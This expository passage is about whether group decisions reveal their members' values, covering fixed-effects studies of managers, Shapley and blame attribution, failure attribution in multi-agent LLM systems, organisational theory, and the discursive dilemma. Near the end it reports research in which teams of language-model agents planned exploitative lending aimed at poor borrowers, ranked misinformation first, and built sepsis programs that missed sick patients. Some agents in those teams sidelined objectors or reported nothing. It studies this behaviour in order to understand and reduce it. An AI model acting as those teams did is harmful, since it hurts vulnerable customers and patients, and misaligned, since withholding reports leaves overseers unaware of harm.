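Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, raised a more basic objection after trying to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly finding weaker ones. When they randomly assigned the managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, the manager effects were generally about as strong as before. This suggests that the method can attribute a style to managers who had no influence on the firm.

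*A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model* (Carow 2024) tested the shuffle on simulated firms. In 10,000 datasets where individuals affected the outcome, their effects remained statistically significant after shuffling in 8,774. Significant effects in shuffled data therefore do not show that the original effects were spurious. In another 10,000 datasets, individuals had no effect, yet the method found significant effects in 2,489. Most of these false findings came from datasets in which few people changed firms.

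The amount of variation that individuals explained was a better sign of real effects. Shuffling reduced that amount in 9,064 of the datasets with real effects, but in only 5,153 of those without, about as many as expected by chance. Carow recommends comparing the reduction in the real data with the reduction in simulated data that have the same pattern of jobs and known individual effects. His results are a reason not to reject the method entirely, but they don't show that Bertrand and Schoar's managers had styles.

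### When few people move

When people move between groups only a few times, the estimates can be wrong even if the model is right. In the grants example, if Ana and Ben had funded one more clinic, perhaps because an unusually good application arrived that month, the estimates for Ana, Ben and Chloe would change from 2, 3 and 4 to 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Ben would then seem as keen on clinics as Chloe. Such accidents would average out over many months, but a person may change employers only once.

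Economists have studied this problem most thoroughly with wages, where they try to separate what a worker can earn anywhere from what a particular firm pays. If only one worker moves between two firms, and her pay rises by 10% because she has just finished a degree, the model attributes the whole raise to the second firm. Such errors cause limited-mobility bias, which exaggerates the differences between firms because pay looks too high at some and too low at others. The errors also hide any tendency of well-paid workers to join well-paying firms, because when the model overestimates a firm's contribution to wages, it underestimates what the firm's workers could earn anywhere.

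In *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022) measured the bias in Austria, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Earlier studies typically attributed between 15% and 25% of the variation in earnings to differences between firms. With one correction method, the estimates for the five countries were between 5% and 13%. Corrections based on different assumptions gave broadly similar results.

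One safeguard is to keep only firms that stay connected when any single mover is removed from the data. In the United States this leaves 22% of firms, but they employ 88% of the workers. A researcher studying teams could apply the same test to a roster to see whether a whole set of comparisons depends on one person's transfer.

Company boards are a difficult case because few directors serve at more than one firm. Carow's data on German supervisory boards cover 4,076 directors at 156 firms, with about 14 seats per board, and only 11% of the directors served at more than one of the firms. In an invented example, he connects two boards through a single director who moves. Four colleagues who served on the first board in the same two years all receive the same estimate, −0.165, because the data contain nothing to distinguish them, even though one might have argued for every decision and another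 against. The comparison between these four and the other board's directors depends entirely on the director who moved.

Carow also finds that estimates of individual effects are too small when several people share an outcome, and that the error grows with the size of the group. Studies that relate these estimates to directors' backgrounds will therefore tend to understate the connection.

### Style, skill and values

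Even a perfect estimate of Ana's effect on a group may not show what she wants. If a group funds fewer clinics with her than with Chloe, she may care less about health, or she may read applications more slowly and fund less of everything. An inventor whose teams produce better patents is probably good at inventing, but may not care about the inventions.

Bertrand and Schoar define style as whatever persists across a manager's jobs, and they leave open whether it reflects preferences, skills or opinions. A manager might borrow heavily because she enjoys risk, because she negotiates good terms with banks, or because she expects interest rates to fall. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a theoretical model to show how small differences in expertise could produce large differences in what firms do. Managers have limited attention, and in a complex environment they devote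 it to what they already do well, which magnifies the initial difference. Two managers with the same goals could then run similar companies in very different ways.

A manager's role can also stay the same when she moves. In Bertrand and Schoar's sample, 58 of the 95 managers who started as finance chiefs moved to the same position elsewhere. If such a manager reduced debt at both firms, she may have done so because both hired her to do it. Observing her in a new group removes the influence of her old colleagues, but not that of her profession, her reputation or the kind of employer that wants her.

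To learn about a manager's values, an observer would need to see what she does when they conflict with what she is good at or has been told to do. For example, a manager known for takeovers might turn down an easy one, against her board's wishes, because it would mean closing a factory. If the observer can establish that this was her reason, the refusal is better evidence of what she cares about than a long list of completed takeovers.

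## Does a member's share of credit or blame reveal what they wanted?

The studies of managers credited each manager with whatever changed when they moved. When a fixed group makes a single decision, nobody moves, so an observer needs another way to divide the credit or blame. Game theorists, engineers and philosophers have proposed several.

### Dividing one decision

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known method in 1953, for dividing the gains of people who cooperate. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and credit each with the difference that his or her arrival makes. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival:

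φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the size of the group, v(S) is what the members in S achieve without the others, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out member i. For a majority vote on the clinic, v(S) is 1 if S contains at least two votes for it and 0 otherwise.

In the foundation's spring vote, Ben and Chloe voted for the clinic and Ana voted for the orchestra. The clinic wins as soon as both Ben and Chloe have arrived. Ben arrives after Chloe in three of the six possible orders, so his Shapley value is 1/2. Chloe's is also 1/2, and Ana's is 0. If all three had voted for the clinic, whoever arrived second would have supplied the deciding vote. Each member is second in two of the six orders, so each would get 1/3.

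A simpler test asks whether the result would have changed if one member had voted the other way.

| Member | Shapley value, 2–1 vote | Could this member alone have changed the result? | Shapley value, 3–0 vote | Could this member alone have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | No | 1/3 | No |
| Ben | 1/2 | Yes | 1/3 | No |
| Chloe | 1/2 | Yes | 1/3 | No |

After a unanimous vote, the simple test assigns every member a share of zero for something they plainly did together. The Shapley value and the NESS test both avoid this mistake, but the NESS test establishes only whether a vote was a cause, not how large a share it deserves. The members' reasons don't affect the result of either method.

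### Credit in teams of learning machines

Engineers face a similar problem when they train several robots or programs together by reinforcement learning. They often have one reward for the whole team, such as the number of parcels that three warehouse robots deliver in an hour. If every robot learns from that number, a robot that spent the hour blocking a doorway is rewarded for the others' work. Credit assignment means dividing the team's result into a share for each member.

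One solution is the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if the robot had taken some default action, such as standing still. If the team delivered 10 parcels but would have delivered 12 with the third robot standing still, that robot's difference reward is −2.

A counterfactual baseline replaces the default action with an average over all the robot's possible actions, weighted by how likely the robot currently is to choose each one, while the others' actions stay fixed. Suppose the third robot blocks the doorway half the time (10 parcels), stands still a quarter of the time (12) and carries parcels the rest of the time (15). The average is 11.75, so blocking scores −1.75 and carrying scores +3.25, and training makes carrying more likely. The system can't observe what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, so it has to learn to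 estimate these totals.

In value decomposition, the system instead learns a score for each robot's actions such that, in the simplest version, the scores add up to the team's expected reward. If each robot then picks its own highest-scoring action, the combined choice is also the best for the team. But the split is partly arbitrary, because adding 1 to all of one robot's scores and subtracting 1 from all of another's changes none of the totals or choices.

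All these methods divide a team reward that the engineers already know, whereas a preference learner has to find the rewards. To use credit assignment on the foundation, somebody would first have to decide what counts as success. Ben's vote would earn him credit for the clinic if success meant the number of patients treated, but blame for the end of the orchestra if it meant the number of concerts performed. We could not learn from either figure that Ben loves music.

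### What the group could have prevented

Blame usually depends on more than votes, because we tend to excuse people who could have prevented an outcome only at great sacrifice. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from an earlier definition for one person:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) / N

δ is how much less likely the person thought the bad outcome would be if she did something else. The extra cost of doing that is c, and N is a number, larger than any cost, that sets how much costs matter. She gets the score for whichever alternative makes it highest.

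This definition fails for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. δ is then close to zero for each of them, so under this definition nobody is to blame when the fish die out.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They ask how much the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating, perhaps by agreeing on fines, and how hard that would have been. The group has little blame if coordinating would have been very hard, for example because no two fishermen speak the same language, and a lot if fines would have been easy to arrange. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Young proved in 1985 that this is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares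 add up to the group's blame, they don't depend on how the members are labeled, and a member who adds at least as much to the blame of every subgroup in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. The first condition is open to dispute. The philosopher Cooper argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility can't be divided, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavor comes from each ingredient.

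Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Every member thinks it would be better for the bill to pass, but members may benefit from voting no, for instance because of their constituents' opinions, as long as the others pass it. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

One of the five believed that each of her six colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that lobbying by all seven members, at a total cost of 700, would raise this to 95%. That would have raised the bill's chance of passing despite her no vote from 54% to nearly 100%, an increase of 0.453. The published results correspond to N = 5,000, so the group's blameworthiness given her beliefs is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000, or 0.39. The table compares her with members who differed from her in one respect.

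| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, and switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no, but switching would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted no, and thought lobbying was less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Voted no, and gave each colleague only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The highest share is more than five times the lowest, although all these people wanted the bill to pass. An observer who took blame as a sign of opposition would infer a disagreement that didn't exist.

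A member's values can even reduce her blame for an outcome she wanted. The cost of an action may include its emotional cost, so a member who hated the bill would have found it painful to vote yes, and that pain would reduce her blame for the bill's failure. Friedenberg and Halpern let the observer replace the member's own costs with those society considers reasonable, which would avoid this result but also remove her feelings from the calculation.

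### Conflicting standards of blame

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) prove that no method of dividing blame can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The shares should add up to the team's total loss. Members who make the same difference should get the same share, and members who could have made no difference should get nothing. A member also shouldn't get more blame for a choice that leaves the team better off, given what the others are doing.

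The stag hunt illustrates the conflict. Together, the two hunters get 6 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Their loss is 6 minus what they get. The last column shows how much the pair would have gained if one hunter alone had made the best choice.

| What they do | Loss | Shapley shares (Ana, Ben) | Gain from one hunter's switch (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
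| Ana stag, Ben hare | 6 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Both hunt hare | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Ben is going to hunt hare anyway, the pair does better when Ana does too. But her Shapley share of the blame then doubles from 1 to 2, because she is no longer doing her part of the best plan. Blaming each hunter for the amount he or she alone could have added to the pair's total removes that problem, but the blame no longer matches the loss. When only Ben hunts hare, this method assigns 8 units of blame for a loss of 6. When both hunt hare, it assigns none for a loss of 4, because they could only have done better by switching together.

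Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that gives Ana a blame of 1.67 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Her blame now falls when she makes the better choice, but part of the loss remains unassigned in both cases. They also simulated an observer who has to estimate how the members behave. Treating the best estimate as certain typically gave a member too much blame, and the excess grew with the observer's uncertainty. Ana's payoffs stay the same throughout the example, so the changes in her share come from her choice and the accounting method, not from what she wants.

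### Which agent made the team fail?

Developers now face this problem with teams of language models. One model might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. When the team gives a wrong answer, the developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, with failures from 127 systems. The best method tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the step where the mistake happened 14.2% of the time.

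Experts set the benchmark's "right" answers by reading the logs and agreeing on a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Several steps may qualify, in which case the benchmark takes the earliest by convention, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, uses another convention. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the blame goes to the checker. Under the Who&When convention, it could go to the inventor. TraceElephant's annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed the difficult cases, scoring 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *ReCast* (2026) used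 three language models as judges instead, and reports that 384 of its 1,496 failures got no majority verdict and needed manual review.

Methods have improved since 2025. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with estimates of how a run would have gone if each agent had worked normally, and finds the labeled step up to 36.2% of the time. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters out the steps that look normal, then shows the rest to a language model. The table gives some results from 2026.

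| Benchmark | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams designed by people | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | 72.2% | 58.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, with the correct answer supplied and reruns allowed | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| LongRCA, real-world subset | 68.8% | 22.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

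In the teams designed by people, random guessing finds the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time, so these methods do get some information from the logs. But a method can name the right agent partly by luck, since the same agent acts at many steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of those teams' failures but the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

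Whether a step was a mistake also depends on what the agent knew. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' instructions and inputs and left only their outputs, accuracy at identifying the mistaken step fell from 30% to 17%.

Some disagreements may have no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought contributed to a failure. All three marked only 16% of the steps that anyone marked, and just one expert marked 56%. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will fault different steps than one who thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Some experts may also have been stricter than others. The paper concludes that several answers can be valid, and that benchmarks with only one made language models look worse at the task than they are.

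Yet an expert's reasonable opinion about a step can be wrong about its effect. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. At about two thirds of the steps that language models had labeled as the first mistake, the chance of success didn't drop. They also tested ten steps that a human annotator had labeled, and it didn't drop at five of them. This agent worked alone, but the labels for teams depend on the same kind of judgment.

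Even a perfect method for assigning credit or blame would reveal little about what the agents in these benchmarks wanted. Their developers gave the whole team one task, and an agent that misread a web page was presumably trying to complete that task, just as the other agents were.

### From contribution to intent

Ben and Chloe each have half the credit for the clinic. Ben would rather have funded music, and Chloe had no strong feelings. Someone who had wanted a clinic for years would also have received half the credit for the same vote, so people with opposite values can receive equal credit.

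A member can also value something strongly and have no effect on the outcome. Ana's share is zero, and it would be zero even if the orchestra mattered more to her than anything else. This can also be true of a member whose preferred option wins. If Chloe decided alone as chair, Ben could badly want the clinic and still get no share of the credit when it won.

To infer what a member intended, an observer needs to know what she knew, what else she could have done, and what she would have given up by dissenting. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blame also uses these factors, but it treats knowledge differently. They mention a drunk driver who believes that he can drive safely. We may blame him based on what he should have believed, but his intentions depend on what he actually believed. Likewise, if Ben had no idea that the orchestra would fold without the grant, his vote is not evidence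 that he was willing to let it fold, even if he was careless not to ask.

A choice shows at most that someone preferred it to the other available options, so an observer needs to know what those options were. Ben voted for the clinic in exchange for Chloe's support for a music school. An observer who didn't know about the trade could conclude that he was indifferent to music.

How much a vote can reveal about a member's preferences depends on the penalty for dissent. Suppose a member is equally likely to favor the clinic or the orchestra, by 1 unit of utility either way, and votes according to Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Her employer then threatens to dismiss her unless she votes for the clinic, which adds 3 to the utility of that vote.

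| What the observer sees | Free vote | Vote under threat |
|---|---|---|
| She votes for the clinic | 73% likely to favor it | 53% likely to favor it |
| She votes for the orchestra | 73% likely to favor it | 87% likely to favor it |

Chloe's vote is almost no evidence of what she wanted if she obeyed the threat, but it is better evidence than a free vote if she defied it. An observer who didn't know about the threat would use 73% in every case, and the foundation's minutes are unlikely to record what Chloe's employer told her.

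An observer who has all these facts may be able to say what a member was trying to achieve with her own vote. Whether she shared an intention with her colleagues or was complicit in theirs is a separate question, and an organization's procedures can also produce a result that nobody intended. A single intention also doesn't establish a value. But what a member stood to lose by her vote can make it informative even when it changed nothing. If Ana had voted for the orchestra under a threat like Chloe's, her vote would be the most revealing of the three, even though her share of the result would still be zero.

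## Why can an organisation act against the values its members hold?

In the foundation's spring vote, each member chose how to vote, even if the choice was tactical. But larger organizations often produce results that nobody chose as a whole, because different people decide different parts at different times, under rules that somebody else wrote. An observer who tries to infer what the members wanted from such a result may wrongly assume that someone decided on the whole result.

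### Goals that take turns

In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, shareholders and others who never settle all their differences. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their view that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", though philosophers dispute the claim that collectivities have no goals.

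Such a coalition can still function if it deals with its conflicting goals one at a time. The political scientist Graham Allison drew on Cyert and March to explain how in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). (He is not the Allison who studied the group attribution error.) When a problem comes up, the unit most concerned with it applies its own priorities, and another unit handles the next problem with different ones.

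Imagine a hospital where the finance office freezes hiring in the spring to stay within budget. By autumn patients are complaining about long waits, so the ward managers bring in agency nurses at twice the usual cost. The hospital ends the year having spent more than permanent staff would have cost, and patients have still waited. Nobody considered the trade-off between spending and waiting times, but a preference learner would still use this record to estimate how much the managers would pay to shorten a wait. Even if an organizational utility function of the kind Csaszar and Eklund calculate fitted the hospital's choices, it wouldn't describe any manager's view of that trade-off.

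A coalition's leaders also have to keep its members' support. According to Gibbons, Cyert and March thought that people in firms often win one another's support by making commitments about policy. He gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. An observer could easily mistake that promise for the dean's own academic preference. Unlike Ben's deal with Chloe, which covered one vote, the dean's promise might affect appointments for years, and the record would then contain dozens of choices that seem to confirm the observer's mistake.

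### Routines and bargains

Allison's main case was the crisis of October 1962, when American officials discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. He wrote that most analysts treat a government as one rational person and ask which goal its action would best serve. Inverse reinforcement learning makes much the same assumption. Allison proposed two alternatives, which he developed in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. One explains government action by the standard procedures of large organizations, and the other by bargaining among officials.

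Procedures can determine which options leaders think they have. Most of Kennedy's advisers, and Kennedy himself, at first liked the idea of an air strike limited to the missiles in Cuba. Air Force planners instead prepared a much larger attack of up to 500 sorties that would also hit airports and storage depots. They never studied the limited strike in detail because they had classified the missiles as "mobile". Civilian experts later worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, which made the limited strike an option again, but the blockade had already begun.

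Moral objections to a surprise attack also influenced the decision. But Kennedy's choice of a blockade doesn't show whether he would have preferred it to a limited strike that he thought would work. An observer who assumed he had that option would probably overestimate his preference for restraint.

Routines can also make people look indifferent or malicious. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American fleet commander had received a war warning and knew that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy secret papers, yet the fleet stayed in the harbor. Allison argues that if the fleet's behavior reflected a plan, its commanders must have been either astonishingly incompetent or part of a conspiracy. Drawing on a history by Roberta Wohlstetter, he argues instead that the Navy was following the same routine on December 7 as on the day before.

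Bargaining can produce results that none of the participants wanted. On October 4, 1962, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were missiles. The successful flight took place ten days later. In the meantime, State Department officials pressed for less risky methods, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes, and the pilots then needed training. The officials probably all cared about the missiles, but each also had a department to defend. Someone who knew only about the delay might think they didn't care much.

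Some of Allison's history is uncertain. For example, he infers from the positions of ships that the Navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, and he acknowledges that his account is somewhat speculative. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book doesn't explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. The errors of inference don't depend on the details of this case, but one crisis can't show how often they occur.

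### The office and the person in it

We don't conclude that a defense lawyer approves of burglary when she argues for a burglar's acquittal, because we know her job requires it. When we know less about a job, we are more likely to mistake its duties for the values of the person doing it.

Allison writes that positions define what officials "both may, and must, do". A US secretary of state advises the president, negotiates with foreign governments and speaks for the State Department. A secretary who objects to a spy flight because of the diplomatic risk may be cautious by temperament, but raising such risks is also part of the job.

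Seeing people swap jobs can help separate the influence of their jobs from that of their own views. Suppose Ana, a foundation's treasurer, proposes spending €200,000 on grants next year, while Ben, who runs the grants program, proposes €500,000. They then swap jobs, and in the same financial conditions Ana proposes €450,000 and Ben €250,000. Ana's proposal rose by €250,000 and Ben's fell by €250,000, so the jobs account for €250,000 of the original €300,000 difference, and Ana's and Ben's own views account for the other €50,000.

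This calculation assumes that each job shifts everyone's proposals equally and that nobody's views change with experience. In real organizations people also choose their jobs. Someone who hates waste may become a treasurer for that reason, in which case her job is some evidence of her values.

Duties also leave room for judgment, especially when they conflict. Allison notes that a secretary of state who gives way to the secretary of defense strains the loyalty of his own department, and that how he resolves such conflicts depends on the person as well as the position. An observer can learn more about a person's values from these decisions than from those where the job allows only one answer. A person who carries out a policy she dislikes may still be acting on a value, such as keeping a promise or respecting an elected government, so her action doesn't show that she values the policy itself.

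### Silence that looks like agreement

Suppose nine managers each privately think that a new product isn't safe enough to sell. Each believes that the other eight think it is safe, and none wants to be the only objector. When the director asks for objections, nobody speaks. Each manager takes the silence as confirmation, and the company launches a product that all nine oppose.

The managers mistook one another's silence for agreement, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Someone who read the minutes would make the same mistake. Supporters and doubters alike would have said nothing, so the silence isn't evidence of what any of the managers thought.

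People may also stay silent when they judge their colleagues correctly, for instance because dissent would reduce their influence, as it did at the Federal Reserve. An anonymous poll before the meeting could help in both cases.

### The same model, alone and in an organization

In all these human cases, the members might have wanted the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying organizations built from copies of a single language model. All the members had the same training, and the researchers could give the same task to one copy working alone.

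The study used 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. These scenarios are based on conduct that had led US federal agencies to take action against companies and others. The agents have roles such as research director or cost analyst and email one another, and a communications director writes the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a manager and several programmers build software. One program recommends news articles, and misinformation attracts more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaving patients untreated saves money.

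AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The software's scores came from running it on test data. The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
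| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one scenario, a bank wanted to make more money from customers who often extended their loans or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minority communities. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to help exploit them and proposed fairer products. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents recommended targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

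Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the graders' original seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals score highly for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to judge what a proposal would do, so that cautious wording would earn no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, only one person rated each proposal, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the graders' (0.57). The ratings are therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

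The transcripts suggest several causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended to ignore the ethics of the whole project. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. Others added warnings to a harmful plan instead of opposing it. In one news task, an agent wrote that the system should minimize misinformation, but another agent's code ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of that system's recommendations, compared with 20% for a system built by a single agent. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the difference in behavior between teams and single agents.

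Opus 4.1 did not help exploit poor borrowers when working alone, though someone who saw only the organization's proposal for the bank would probably expect it to. The difference came from how the work was organized. Nobody had outvoted the agents or replaced them with worse ones.

The single agent's behavior is also an imperfect guide to the model's values, because it depends on the instructions too. Shen and colleagues could steer single agents toward recommending misinformation by telling them to ignore ethics. On the sepsis task, the single agents still refused to send patients home when doing so would be life-threatening. Because that refusal persisted across different instructions, it is better evidence of something like a value.

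The gap doesn't appear in every model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organizations. Organizations of GPT-5-Mini agents often failed at the business task because the agents couldn't format their emails correctly. The tasks were chosen because profit and ethics conflict in them, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary work.

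### When safety is nobody's job

Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on similar sepsis and news tasks, with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the detection rate of the team's sepsis program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points.

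Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would prevent a harm when alone fail to do so in a group. Each programmer was assigned one part of the system. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the repair was someone else's job, and others reported nothing.

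Single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, averaged over the five models. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points. They assigned the team structures at random but could only observe these behaviors, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant.

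The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points. For the news task, the score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | News score |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety requirements | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
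| Safety lead and written requirements | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The chat's effect on sepsis and the safety lead's effect on news could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The safety lead had a clear duty to check the whole system and the authority to change anyone's code. The written requirements seem to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

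For Mythos Preview, combining a safety lead with written requirements increased the share of sepsis cases that were caught by 84 percentage points, so the ordinary team must have caught 16% or less on average. An observer who had only that team's program might conclude that the model cared little whether patients died, even though a few changes to the instructions would have made a team of the same model seem to care a great deal.

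### From AI teams to people

How much of this applies to people is uncertain. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that research on firms can help engineers design AI teams, but they consider the two fundamentally different. Language models have no human life experience, and their incentives come from a reward function rather than an employment contract. The agents in these experiments also knew only what was in their instructions, messages and shared files. Human colleagues might notice a danger sooner because they can also talk informally, but the risk of losing their jobs might make them less willing than an AI agent to speak up.

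Diffusion of responsibility was first studied in people. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students who didn't report the emergency were often visibly upset, so their inaction was poor evidence that they didn't care.

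Those students were strangers with no assigned duties, whereas people in a firm have managers, procedures and a shared history. Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* examines a setting more like a firm. She traced the decision largely to routines that had made a known danger seem acceptable, rather than to managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. But a historical case can't show what each manager would have decided alone.

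Researchers could match the AI experiments more closely by giving each member of a real committee the complete case and asking for a private decision before the group meets. The friends who ranked restaurants in Tokyo did something similar. For a factory closure or a product launch, each director would have to consider the workers, the customers and the accounts together, which perhaps nobody in the company normally has to do.

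## Can a group have a goal that no member has?

A committee can adopt a plan that most of its members oppose, even if each of them studies the whole case and votes honestly. Suppose the foundation's bylaws require the committee to fund a clinic if the district needs one and the applicant could run it well, and to refuse otherwise. Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the application as follows.

| | Does the district need a clinic? | Could the applicant run it well? | Should the foundation fund it? |
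|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee refuses the grant if it votes on the grant itself. But if it votes on the two premises and applies the bylaws to the answers, it funds the clinic, even though Ana and Ben both think it should refuse.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it. A majority can say yes to each question even though only one judge says yes to both and therefore finds the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) argues that any group that has to judge connected questions can face the same difficulty. The paper calls this the discursive dilemma because the group must choose between following its members'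 views on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

With two premises, at least one member must agree with the grant, because only a minority rejects each premise and two minorities can't include everybody. With three premises, it is possible that nobody agrees. In List and Pettit's example, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they could bear the loss of pay.

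| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the votes on the premises, it will buy the guard, install it and cancel the raise. A person who wanted to prevent electrocutions would do the same, but no worker wanted the company to do it. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second thinks the danger is minor, and the third can't afford to lose the raise. An observer who saw only the purchase might wrongly conclude that these people put safety before money.

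### Why groups accept such results

A group that votes only on conclusions may be unable to justify its decisions. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) points out that many groups, including trusts that follow a founder's instructions and committees that award contracts, have to base their decisions on stated grounds.

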